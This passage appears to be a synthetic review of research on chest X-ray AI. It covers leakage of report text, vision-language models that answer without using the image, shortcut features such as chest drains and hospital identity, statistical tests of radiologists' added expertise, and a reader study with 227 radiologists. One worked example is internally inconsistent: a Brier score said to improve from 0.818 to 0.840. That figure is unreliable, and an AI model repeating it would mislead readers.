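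Full radiology reports might add more than the nine findings did. The findings are yes-or-no entries on a screening form, and most participants were healthy enough to have few of them. A radiologist's written description of a badly damaged lung could reveal much more about the patient's chance of dying.

*Mortality Prediction from Patient's First Day PAAC Radiograph* (2025) applies the same idea to sicker patients, those on their first day in intensive care. It also describes an earlier model that predicted death within 30 days of pneumonia with an AUC of 0.80, and did better when combined with CURB-65, a score that doctors calculate from a few simple measurements. The improvement shows that CURB-65 adds information to the image, but not how much better the combination is than CURB-65 alone.

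Other researchers now combine sources from the start. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical study of using radiology reports and images*, used both reports and images to improve predictions of death in intensive care. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection on Chest Radiography*, built a model to find lung nodules in high-risk adults and checked how well it predicted death. A combined model can be more accurate without showing which source improved the predictions, so Lu and colleagues' comparison with and without the image is still useful even though their network is old.

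### Outcomes radiologists were not asked to predict

The radiologists in the two screening trials were asked to look for signs of disease that might need attention, not to predict who would die within 12 years. If a 74-year-old smoker's X-ray showed no nodule, no fluid and a normal heart, the radiologist was right to leave every box on the form unticked, even if the patient looked frail on the image. The AUC of 0.58 therefore measures how well the findings recorded on the form predict death, and is weak evidence of how well a radiologist could predict it.

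Radiologists have also had little chance to learn this task. Lu and colleagues point out that doctors may read thousands of chest X-rays in a career but rarely find out what happened to the patients a decade later. The network was trained on 85,748 X-rays from people whose later survival was known. It may have learned from signs, such as calcium in the wall of the aorta, that radiologists can see but have never been able to connect with an outcome.

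Bhave and colleagues' comparison is fairer but has a similar problem. They told the radiologists that the study was about thickened and dilated ventricles, set no time limit, and left out two other conditions that make the heart look large. But they asked the radiologists to mark cardiomegaly, and a ventricle can have thick walls without looking enlarged from outside. The model was trained on the wall measurements themselves, which could explain some of its advantage.

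Shreekumar's results are harder to explain this way. The human frontier reflects what radiologists achieve in ordinary reports, so individual radiologists can fall short of it even though nobody asked any of them to predict a blood test. The objection still applies to the machine frontier, which compares an algorithm that predicts heart health with radiologists who were writing reports for other doctors.

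Researchers could test whether radiologists lack training in predicting outcomes or can't perceive the relevant signs by telling them the outcomes of a few hundred patients, then asking them for probabilities on new ones. If the radiologists then matched the model, a hospital could get much of the same information by training them and adding a line to the report form. If they were still less accurate, the model would probably be using signs that radiologists can't see or can't weigh reliably.

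## Tests for leaked report text and unused images in combined models

Many newer models take both the X-ray and some text, and they often score higher than models that take the X-ray alone. A higher score doesn't prove that image and text complement each other. The text may contain the answer, because the radiologist wrote it after seeing the image and the labels come from the same words. The model may also barely use the image and instead guess from the text and from how common each answer is. Two studies from 2026 test for these problems.

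### Text from before and after the reading

The indication exists before anyone reads the X-ray, and the radiologist writes the findings and impression afterwards. A model meant to help with the reading can therefore use the indication but not the rest of the report.

In *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design*, Kamran Shahid and Muhammad Munwar Iqbal measured how much this matters. They took 15,000 examinations with two images each from ReXGradient-160K, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports, and trained models to predict five findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, edema, pleural effusion and consolidation. The labels came from CheXbert, a program that extracts them from the findings and impression. The average AUCs on 1,349 test examinations were:

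| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| One image | 0.643 |
| Two images | 0.694 |
| Indication | 0.749 |
| Two images and indication | 0.780 |
| Findings and impression | 0.979 |
| Two images, findings and impression | 0.953 |

The report text does better without the images than with them. The 0.979 mostly shows that a model can reproduce CheXbert's output from the text CheXbert used. Looking only at the results for two images, with and without the findings and impression, could therefore mislead a reader into concluding that the report adds a great deal to the images.

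The report determines the labels, so the images can't add anything to it in this test. Adding them lowered the AUC by 0.026 because of how the combined model learned, not because of a fault in the images. A version that could reduce the weight on each source reached an AUC of 0.972.

Deleting the obvious words from reports doesn't fix the leak. Shahid and Iqbal removed the names of the five findings, then removed synonyms and descriptive phrases. The AUC of the text alone was still 0.974 after the first step and 0.973 after the second. Reports also describe a finding's location, size, change and treatment, and much of that remains. Most doctors could still guess the finding if "pleural effusion" were deleted from "small left pleural effusion, larger than yesterday, consider drainage".

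The indication is a fairer input, and it seems to help. Adding it to the two images raised the AUC from 0.694 to 0.780, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Only seven of the test indications named one of the five findings, and deleting those names made almost no difference. The indication probably helps by giving context, such as a follow-up for heart failure.

These results do not show that the indication is more informative than the X-ray. The researchers used an image network trained on everyday photographs and did not adjust it for X-rays, so its 0.694 is probably well below what the images allow. The indication also has an advantage when the labels come from reports, because it influences which findings the radiologist mentions.

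### Why results are grouped by patient

The 1,349 test examinations came from 1,136 patients. X-rays of the same person tend to look alike, so a model that gets one wrong will often get the others wrong too. Treating them as independent evidence makes a result look more certain than it is.

Shahid and Iqbal therefore drew 1,136 patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and included every examination from each patient drawn. They recalculated the AUC, repeated the process 2,000 times, and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. They also kept all of each patient's examinations in the same training, validation or test set. With so few repeat examinations, resampling by patient probably changed their intervals only slightly. It would matter more in MIMIC-CXR, which has more examinations per patient.

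### Taking the image away

A vision-language model combines a language model with a network that encodes images, to answer questions about pictures. A high score on such questions doesn't prove that the model used the picture. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model on questions and answers with the images removed. On new questions from a chest radiology benchmark, this model scored higher than the leading vision-language models and human radiologists.

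Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems with downloadable weights. Five were vision-language models, two received only the question text, and one received only the image. The researchers asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Most asked whether a finding was present, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report described the image correctly.

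It is hard to tell how much a model uses X-rays from how far its accuracy falls when they are removed. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, three of the vision-language models output "No" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy then depended only on how often "No" was correct. On a test where 90% of the correct answers are "No", such a model would score 90% with the cat photograph and appear not to use X-rays. On a test where every finding is present, it would score zero and appear to depend on X-rays completely, even if it used real X-rays the same way in both tests.

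### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

The researchers' main test avoids this problem by always showing a real chest X-ray. They asked each question again with another patient's image, once with the same label for the finding and once with the opposite label. If a model is using relevant parts of the image, its answers should change much more often when the label is opposite than when it is the same.

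| Vision-language model | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers that changed, same label | Correct answers that changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med's answers were all "Yes". When the X-ray was replaced, Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so they didn't depend on the finding. The other three models used the image, but when the new X-ray had the opposite label, about half of their correct answers stayed the same and so became wrong. Each model showed the same pattern on 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

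Ordinary accuracy hides much of this. A version of MedGemma that received no images scored 55.3%, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, it scored 91.8%, mainly because it nearly always answered "Yes".

For a fairer comparison, Lotfinia and colleagues used only the 1,976 questions that can't be answered without the X-ray, and averaged the accuracy on "Yes" and "No" questions so that always giving the same answer scores 50%. Gemma beat the text-only MedGemma by 10.4 percentage points, so the image made a real but modest contribution. The system that received only the image did slightly better than Gemma, so a language model had no obvious advantage on these questions.

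These results may not apply to the strongest models. Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed systems, and they shrank the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels.

### What the radiologists did

Two radiologists answered the same kind of question for 200 cases, half of which had the finding. They were right 86% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% to 73% for the eight systems. The systems that used the image were less accurate than the radiologists mostly because they reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the cases without it.

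The radiologists saw larger images, at 512 by 512 pixels, which probably explains some of the gap. They agreed with each other in only 81% of cases, and the reference labels came partly from automatically labelled reports, so some of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

Three radiologists also read 80 cases, all with the finding present, and scored between 59% and 81%. The text-only MedGemma scored 84%, and LLaVA-Med, which output "Yes" every time, scored 100%. A comparison with radiologists therefore means little unless it includes enough patients without the finding.

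The researchers also covered the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 18% to 34% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image, compared with 3% to 10% when they covered an area of the same size in a far corner. Covering the marked region also changed only 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of the other's. Evidence often extends beyond the marked region, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the finding.

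### Shortcuts in the image

Swapping images shows that a model uses something in the X-ray, but not what it uses. A patient with a pneumothorax may also have a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and a model could be detecting the tube. A model that relies on something that tends to accompany a finding, instead of the finding itself, is using a shortcut.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2019) reports that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in a large public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed a drain. A network trained on the collection had an AUC of 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Patients with a drain are already receiving treatment, so the model was worse at detecting the cases where a warning would be most useful. *Detecting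 Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) also reports that excluding images with drains lowered performance on CheXpert.

The gap was much smaller for MedCLIP, a newer model that learned from images and text. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, measured AUCs of 0.840 in patients with drains and 0.812 in those without. This doesn't show that MedCLIP avoids the shortcut, because patients with drains were compared only with each other, and detecting a drain doesn't help when every patient has one. The drain labels were also unreliable, missing a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected.

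A model can also use the equipment as a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the NIH, where 1.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Much of the combined score came from recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

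To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia in the training images | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at a third |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The uneven split made the model look much better at the hospitals it had learned from and probably worse elsewhere. The figures for the third hospital group, in Indiana, are imprecise because it had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the contrast is large.

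Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai used one manufacturer's portable scanners on its wards and another's in its emergency department. A network could tell the two groups of images apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%). A model could therefore learn to use the scanner as a sign of how sick the patient is.

### When a prediction helps a clinician

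A shortcut can predict an outcome well without giving doctors new information. Recognising Mount Sinai's images is useless in Indiana and adds nothing for doctors at Mount Sinai, who already know which hospital they are in. Testing at other hospitals would not expose a model's reliance on chest drains, because doctors everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that relies on common medical practice may work well at other hospitals and still have little clinical value.

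A better test is whether the model still predicts the outcome among patients who look the same to the doctor. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to hip X-rays. The model's AUC fell from 0.78 on ordinary test images to 0.67 when patients with and without fractures were matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, close to guessing, when they were also matched on scanner, department, the urgency of the order and other details of the hospital's routine. An earlier fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 after similar matching, although with fewer variables available, so good performance doesn't have to come from shortcuts.

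A model that relies on facts the doctor already knows can also do harm. If the model raises its estimate because the patient is old, and the doctor then raises it again for the same reason, age counts twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a clinician who combines the model's prediction with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The simulated clinician's AUC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that learned from both together, but above the 0.79 from the patient's details alone.

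### Four checks on the blood-test study

These studies suggest four checks for any claim that models and reports complement each other. Guo and colleagues' study of five image models on MIMIC-CXR clearly passes one of them.

An outcome independent of the report prevents the leak that Shahid and Iqbal measured. Guo and colleagues meet this condition by using blood tests.

Text should also be limited to what was available at the time of the decision. The five image models receive no text, so the report can't leak into their predictions. Comparing them with the findings and impression is also reasonable, since the question is what a model adds to a finished report. However, Guo and colleagues don't say when the blood tests were taken. If a radiologist already knew that a patient's troponin was high, that could have made a report of edema more likely, and the report labels would then include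 information from the test itself. Restricting the study to blood tests taken after the report would solve this.

Removing the image is a necessary test for models that combine images with text, but it would tell us little about these five models, which use only an image. It is unclear whether they detect signs of heart disease or rely on shortcuts, such as pacemakers or the portable scanners used for the sickest patients. Guo and colleagues describe no test for this. They could match patients on age, sex, ward, scanner and visible devices, as Badgeley and colleagues did, and measure how much of the models' contribution remains.

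There is also no validation at another hospital. The training and test images all come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so a model could have scored better by using patterns specific to that hospital's equipment and routines. The estimate of what each model adds to the report labels therefore applies only to that hospital's patients.

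## CheXpert cases that models cannot tell apart and radiologists can

Guo and colleagues measured how much reports add to image models on average, but an average doesn't show which patients benefit from a radiologist's judgment. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) looked for such patients in the CheXpert test set. They selected patients for whom eight image models all gave the same answer, then checked whether radiologists could tell who was ill. Their method extends an earlier test that can be done by hand.

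### Swapping decisions between identical patients

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) starts with pairs of patients whose recorded data are identical. An algorithm that uses only those data must make the same prediction for both patients. If a doctor correctly distinguishes between such patients more often than chance, the doctor must know something that isn't in the data.

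To test for this, the researchers randomly choose about half of the pairs and swap the doctor's two decisions in each. They count the errors, then repeat this many times. If the doctor has no extra information, the shuffled decisions should do as well as the real ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do better than the doctor, with each tie counting as half.

Here are six invented pairs, in which a doctor should admit the ill patients and send the others home:

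| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Doctor's errors | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ill, admitted | Well, sent home | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Ill, admitted | Well, sent home | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Ill, admitted | Well, sent home | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Ill, admitted | Well, admitted | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Well, admitted | Well, sent home | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Ill, sent home | Well, admitted | 2 | 0 |

The doctor makes four errors, and randomly swapping the decisions within pairs gives six on average. A swap changes the number of errors only when the two patients had different outcomes and the doctor treated them differently, as in pairs 1, 2, 3 and 6. There are 16 ways to swap or keep these four pairs. One gives fewer errors than the doctor made and four give the same number. Counting each tie as half, the p-value is 3/16, or 19%. Six pairs are too few to show that this doctor has information the model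 lacks.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. They treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. They paired patients who matched on all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score whose inputs include blood tests, blood pressure and pulse. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping the two patients' admission decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two (p < 0.001). Among 100 pairs, it would have added errors in five and removed errors in one (p = 0.061).

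The doctors passed this test even though they were less accurate than the score. Their decisions were right for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. Most of that gap comes from the doctors' caution. They admitted 86% of patients and caught 99% of those who needed care, while the rule would have caught 73%. But they also knew things that the score omits, possibly including whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

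One weakness is that the decision can affect the outcome. If a doctor admits a patient, a specialist may treat the bleeding, and that treatment counts as a bad outcome. If the doctor sends an identical patient home, the bleeding might stop by itself. This would make the doctor's decisions look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues think the problem is limited, because they counted patients who had to return and because a different doctor usually decides on the treatment.

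### Why X-rays need a different method

No two chest X-rays are identical, so researchers would have to pair similar ones. This works only if a radiologist would read both images in much the same way, and image models seem to be poor at identifying such pairs. In a test reported in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), radiologists saw one X-ray and chose which of two others was clinically more similar to it. Two radiologists made the same choice in 73 of 100 cases, but no model matched the radiologists' choices significantly more often than chance.

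If researchers paired X-rays that a model treats as similar, a radiologist might still see obvious differences between them. The swapping test would then make it look as if the radiologist had information from outside the image, when the radiologist had only read the image better than the model.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah instead choose a class of models and look for patients whom none of those models can tell apart. They call a group of patients α-indistinguishable if every model *f* in the class satisfies

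|Cov(*f*(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group. X is the patient's X-ray, Y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise, and α is a small tolerance. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For a model that outputs only yes or no, it equals the share of patients with a "yes" multiplied by how much their rate of illness exceeds the group's. The covariance is zero if patients with a "yes" are ill no more often than the rest of the group, or if the model gives everyone the same answer.

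A multicalibrated partition divides all the patients into groups like this. Knowing a patient's group can be very informative, but the models add almost no information within a group.

If the class contains only the one invented model, the 1,000 invented patients from earlier fall into two groups, 400 with a "high" output and 600 with a "low" output. The radiologist can still separate patients within each group. In the "high" group, 80% of patients with a positive report are ill, compared with 30% of those with a negative one. In the "low" group, the figures are 40% and 8%.

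### When a radiologist improves on every model

The main theorem covers any group in such a partition. Suppose we predict the outcome from the radiologist's judgment, using a linear regression fitted within the group. Then for every model in the class,

regression's error + 4 × Cov(radiologist, Y)² ≤ model's error + 2α

where "error" means the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. The regression therefore beats every model in the class if the radiologist's covariance with the outcome is larger than √(α/2).

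The proof compares the models and the regression with a baseline that gives every patient the group's average rate of illness. The models' predictions hardly track the outcome within the group, so none of them can improve on this baseline by more than 2α. The regression improves on it by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the radiologist's judgments. That variance is at most 1/4 because the judgments lie between 0 and 1, so the improvement is at least four times the squared covariance.

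In the invented "high" group, 55% of patients are ill, and predicting 55% for everyone gives an error of 0.2475. The radiologist's reports are positive for half of the group, and 80% of those patients are ill. The covariance between the reports and illness is therefore 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.125. Using the reports reduces the error by 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625, to 0.185.

The theorem also shows when to ignore the radiologist's judgment, because the regression gives it no weight in any group where it is unrelated to the outcome. But the guarantee applies only to the regression. The radiologist's own yes-or-no calls can be informative and still contain more mistakes than a model's.

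### Eight models and three radiologists

The eight models came from a public competition to read X-rays like those in CheXpert. *CheXphotogenic* (2020) describes them as the best available from a leaderboard of 94 in November 2019. Each combined 8 to 32 networks, mostly DenseNets. The test set was the 500 examinations described earlier, with the same panel of five radiologists and the same three for comparison.

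On average, the models and the radiologists did about equally well. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) compared them using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a reader's yes-or-no calls and the panel's verdicts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for calls unrelated to the verdicts. Over five findings, the average MCC was 0.570 for the models and 0.568 for the radiologists. For atelectasis, the models scored 0.587 and the radiologists 0.548, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models were significantly better at detecting an enlarged heart, and the radiologists were significantly better at detecting pleural effusion.

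Alur, Raghavan and Shah concentrated on atelectasis. For 148 of the 500 patients (29.6%), all eight models gave a positive result. The models' yes-or-no outputs therefore can't separate anyone in this group. The rates in the paper imply that the panel found atelectasis in 106 of the 148 and not in the other 42:

| Reader | Correctly called positive (of 106) | Correctly cleared (of 42) | Accuracy |
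|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 71.6% |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 (84.0%) | 18 (42.9%) | 72.3% |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 (72.6%) | 20 (47.6%) | 65.5% |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 (93.4%) | 8 (19.0%) | 72.3% |

All three radiologists' calls contained information that the models' yes-or-no outputs lacked. Among the patients Radiologist 1 called positive, 79% had atelectasis according to the panel, compared with 49% of those Radiologist 1 called negative. The figures were 78% and 59% for Radiologist 2, and 74% and 47% for Radiologist 3. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance (chi-squared p-values of about 0.0005, 0.02 and 0.02, respectively).

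However, the radiologists were hardly more accurate than the models. Radiologist 1 cleared 35 patients of atelectasis, correctly for 18 and wrongly for 17, and so made one more correct call than the models. Radiologist 3 also made one more, and Radiologist 2 made nine fewer. Alur and colleagues write that the radiologists outperform all eight algorithms in this group, which is true by MCC. But any reader who gives every patient the same answer has an MCC of zero, even if most of those answers are right.

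The extra information could still change decisions. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose chance of atelectasis is at least 60%. Using only the models' outputs, the doctor would treat all 148 patients, because 72% of the group have it. With Radiologist 1's calls as well, the doctor would not treat the 35 patients whose chance is only 49%.

Using the radiologists' calls would reduce the average squared error modestly. Within the group, predicting from Radiologist 1's calls would lower it by about 0.016, and the other two radiologists' calls would lower it by 0.008 and 0.007. The group contains only 30% of the patients, so the gain across the whole test set is 0.005 or less, not counting any gain for the other 352 patients.

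Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern for pleural effusion and consolidation, where at least two of the radiologists did better than the models on a sizable minority of patients. The results for edema and an enlarged heart looked similar, but there were too few cases to be sure.

### What the yes-or-no outputs leave out

The models return a probability for each finding, and Rajpurkar and colleagues used those probabilities to calculate an average AUC of 0.885 for atelectasis. Alur and colleagues grouped patients using only the yes-or-no versions, so the 148 patients could include one with a probability of 0.55 and another with 0.99. If the 42 patients without atelectasis tended to have lower probabilities, the models could distinguish some of them from the patients who had it.

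Reducing the models' probabilities to yes or no can make radiologists seem to add more than they do. To check for this, researchers could predict the panel's verdicts for the 148 cases from the eight probabilities, then see whether adding a radiologist's calls improves the predictions. Guo and colleagues' study has the opposite problem, since reducing reports to labels can exaggerate what image models add.

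Forming the groups from probabilities would be harder. By a rule in the paper's appendix, a group is guaranteed to be α-indistinguishable if each model's outputs within it span at most 4α. For an α of 0.01, patients in a group would need probabilities within 0.04 of each other on all eight models, so 500 patients would probably split into many tiny groups.

The same rule offers no useful guarantee for the other 352 patients, who include everyone on whom the models disagreed. If a model gives one patient a 0 and another a 1, its outputs span the full range and α is 0.25. The covariance of two yes-or-no variables can never exceed 0.25, so an α of 0.25 rules nothing out. The result for the 148 patients doesn't depend on a guarantee for the 352.

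### Is the result a lower bound?

Alur and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, while in a hospital they would also have the patient's history and earlier images. The researchers used the radiologists' calls directly, and fitting a regression to them would make better use of what the radiologists know.

Everything the radiologists added in this experiment was visible on the X-ray, so in principle a better model could learn to detect it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that radiologists bring information from outside the image.

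The lower bound also depends on the panel being right. The three radiologists and the five on the panel had similar training and read the same images, so they probably shared some habits and mistakes. The models learned mainly from report labels, which follow different conventions. For example, Irvin and colleagues got their best results for atelectasis by counting uncertain mentions as positive. A model trained that way might label doubtful cases positive when a panel would label them negative. The three radiologists would then look better than the models only because they shared the panel's conventions.

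*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) shows that measured performance on atelectasis depends on the reference standard. On MIMIC-CXR, one model had an AUC of 0.81 against labels based on images and 0.71 against labels from the impressions of reports. Another model's AUC was 0.68 against the image labels and 0.55 against the report labels. Most of the models did better against the image labels, though one did slightly worse.

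A fairly small number of shared mistakes could remove the advantage. The panel and Radiologist 1 both cleared the same 18 of the 148 patients of atelectasis. Suppose CT scans showed that 10 of these 18 had it, and that the panel was right about everyone else. Then 77% of the patients Radiologist 1 cleared would have atelectasis, compared with 79% of those called positive, so Radiologist 1's calls would add almost nothing. The panel would have to be wrong about more than half of these 18 patients, which seems unlikely, but the study has no CT scans to rule it out.

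The blood-test study avoids this problem, and its report labels improved on all five image models, including the Vision Transformer. This makes it more plausible that radiologists add real information, although the study covers a different condition and its radiologists had more than the image when they wrote their reports.

### Stronger models and larger classes

The result holds only relative to the eight models, which date from 2019. If another model could separate the 42 patients from the 106, the group would no longer be indistinguishable. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with newer image models.

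A newer model isn't necessarily better at this task, though. *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) describes a leading entry in the same competition that already had an average AUC of 0.930 on the test set. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) presents a model that explains its readings in words and has an average F1 of 0.606 for the five CheXpert findings. CheXzero had the same score in 2022, and the three radiologists had 0.619.

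Some evidence suggests that newer models still read X-rays differently from radiologists. *ReXVQA* (2025) compared eight AI models with three radiologists on questions about chest X-rays. The radiologists agreed strongly with each other but less with the models, with a kappa typically between 0.3 and 0.5, even when their accuracy was similar. If models and radiologists make different mistakes, each could correct some of the other's. But disagreement alone doesn't show that either has information the other lacks, because a model that makes random mistakes will also disagree with radiologists.

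Another way to test whether the result depends on the eight models is to use a much larger class of models. Alur, Raghavan and Shah did this in a task outside medicine. People looked at a photo of a group and guessed whether the group had solved an escape-room puzzle. The class contained every decision tree with up to five levels of questions about 33 features of the photo, such as the number of people. There are infinitely many such trees, so the researchers couldn't check each one. Instead they used boosting, which builds up a single predictor until no tree in the class can improve it much, and then grouped photos with similar predictions.

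The predictor was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. Yet among photos that the predictor rated alike, people's guesses were still related to the outcome. This may be because the people saw the whole photo, while the tree-based predictor had only 33 facts about it. A network that reads the pixels of an X-ray isn't limited in this way, so this result is weak evidence about how long radiologists would keep their advantage over better networks.

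Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the same approach to the 3,617 patients with bleeding. Exact matching split their 2,893 training patients into 669 groups with identical data, most of them too small to show which patients needed a doctor's judgment. Using the class of all trees with up to three levels, they reduced these to seven groups. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions were still related to the outcome, except in the highest-risk group, where the doctors admitted everyone.

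Using the doctors' decisions had little effect on overall accuracy. Among 724 patients set aside for testing, it lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, or about 6%. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily, and Alur and colleagues concluded that the improvement was not significant. Comparing the two errors patient by patient would have been a more sensitive test, but the improvement would have been just as small.

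A hospital might get more from its doctors by consulting them only about the group where their judgment adds most. In the same data, such a policy automated 86% of decisions and reduced admissions among patients who didn't need care from 77% to 54%. But it caught only 97.4% of those who did need care, below the 99% that guidelines call for. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that choosing where to rely on the doctor is hardest when the doctor knows things the system doesn't.

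## An experiment giving 227 radiologists AI predictions and patient history

Even if an image model has information that a radiologist lacks, the radiologist may not use it well. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by having 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. They first released their paper in July 2023 and last revised it in August 2026.

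### What the radiologists saw

The 324 cases came from Stanford's hospitals. Each had a frontal X-ray, and none of the patients had an earlier one. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the ordering doctor's reason for the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

The AI was the model that Irvin and colleagues trained on CheXpert's report labels. It gives a probability for each finding from the image alone. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate the model was and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

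The radiologists used sliders to give the probability of each finding, and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the public version of the data, Collab-CXR. It covers 104 findings arranged in a hierarchy. For example, "airspace opacity" includes edema and pneumonia. Agarwal and colleagues' main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality, which covers the heart and the centre of the chest.

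For the reference standard, five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York read all 324 cases with the patient history but without the AI. The researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with these five specialists.

### Three experimental designs

| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
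|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 159 | 33 | 35 |
| Cases per radiologist | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Readings per radiologist | 60 | 240 | 100 |
| Conditions | 15 cases in each of the four | Every case in all four | Every case without AI, then with it |

In Design 1, no radiologist read the same case twice, so memory couldn't affect the results. But the researchers couldn't compare a radiologist's opinions of the same patient with and without AI. Designs 2 and 3 allowed that comparison. In Design 2, at least two weeks passed before a radiologist saw a case again, and predictions shown in one session had no detectable influence on the next. In Design 3, the AI always came second, so a change of opinion could have come from the second look rather than the AI. The average effects were similar in all three designs, which makes it unlikely that memory or order explains them.

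### A small gain from history and none from the AI

When the radiologists saw only the X-ray, their probabilities differed from the panel's verdict (scored as 0% or 100%) by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Adding the patient history reduced this gap by 0.9 points, or 4%. Adding the AI's predictions increased it by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to them. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. When the researchers used a regression to combine the AI's predictions with the probabilities of radiologists who had the patient history, the AUC rose to 0.88. The radiologists therefore had some information that the AI lacked, and a better way of combining their probabilities with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than either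 alone.

The average effect of the AI was close to zero because its benefits and harms canceled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

Some of this harm may come from how the researchers measured accuracy. Unlike the Brier score, the average gap can be better for an exaggerated estimate than for a correct one. Suppose the true chance of a finding is 20%, and a radiologist raises an estimate from 5% to 20% after seeing the AI's prediction. The average gap grows from 23 points to 32, even though the new estimate is correct, while the Brier score improves from 0.818 to 0.840.

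This can't explain all of the harm, because radiologists also made more wrong decisions about treatment and follow-up when the AI was uncertain. Even on that measure, a sensible precaution counts as a mistake if the finding turns out to be absent. But giving radiologists the AI's predictions was still rarely the best option when the researchers later treated a missed finding as twice as bad as a false alarm, in line with the radiologists' own choices.

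### How the results depend on the reference standard

The panel had the patient's history, so radiologists who also had it may have agreed with the panel more often partly because they had read the same notes. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other standards to check how much the choice of standard mattered. The table gives the change in the average gap in percentage points, with approximate 95% margins of error. A negative number means that radiologists became more accurate.

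| Reference standard | Effect of AI | Effect of history |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's verdict (main result) | +0.3 ± 0.8 | −0.9 ± 0.8 |
| Panel's average probability | −0.6 ± 0.6 | −0.7 ± 0.6 |
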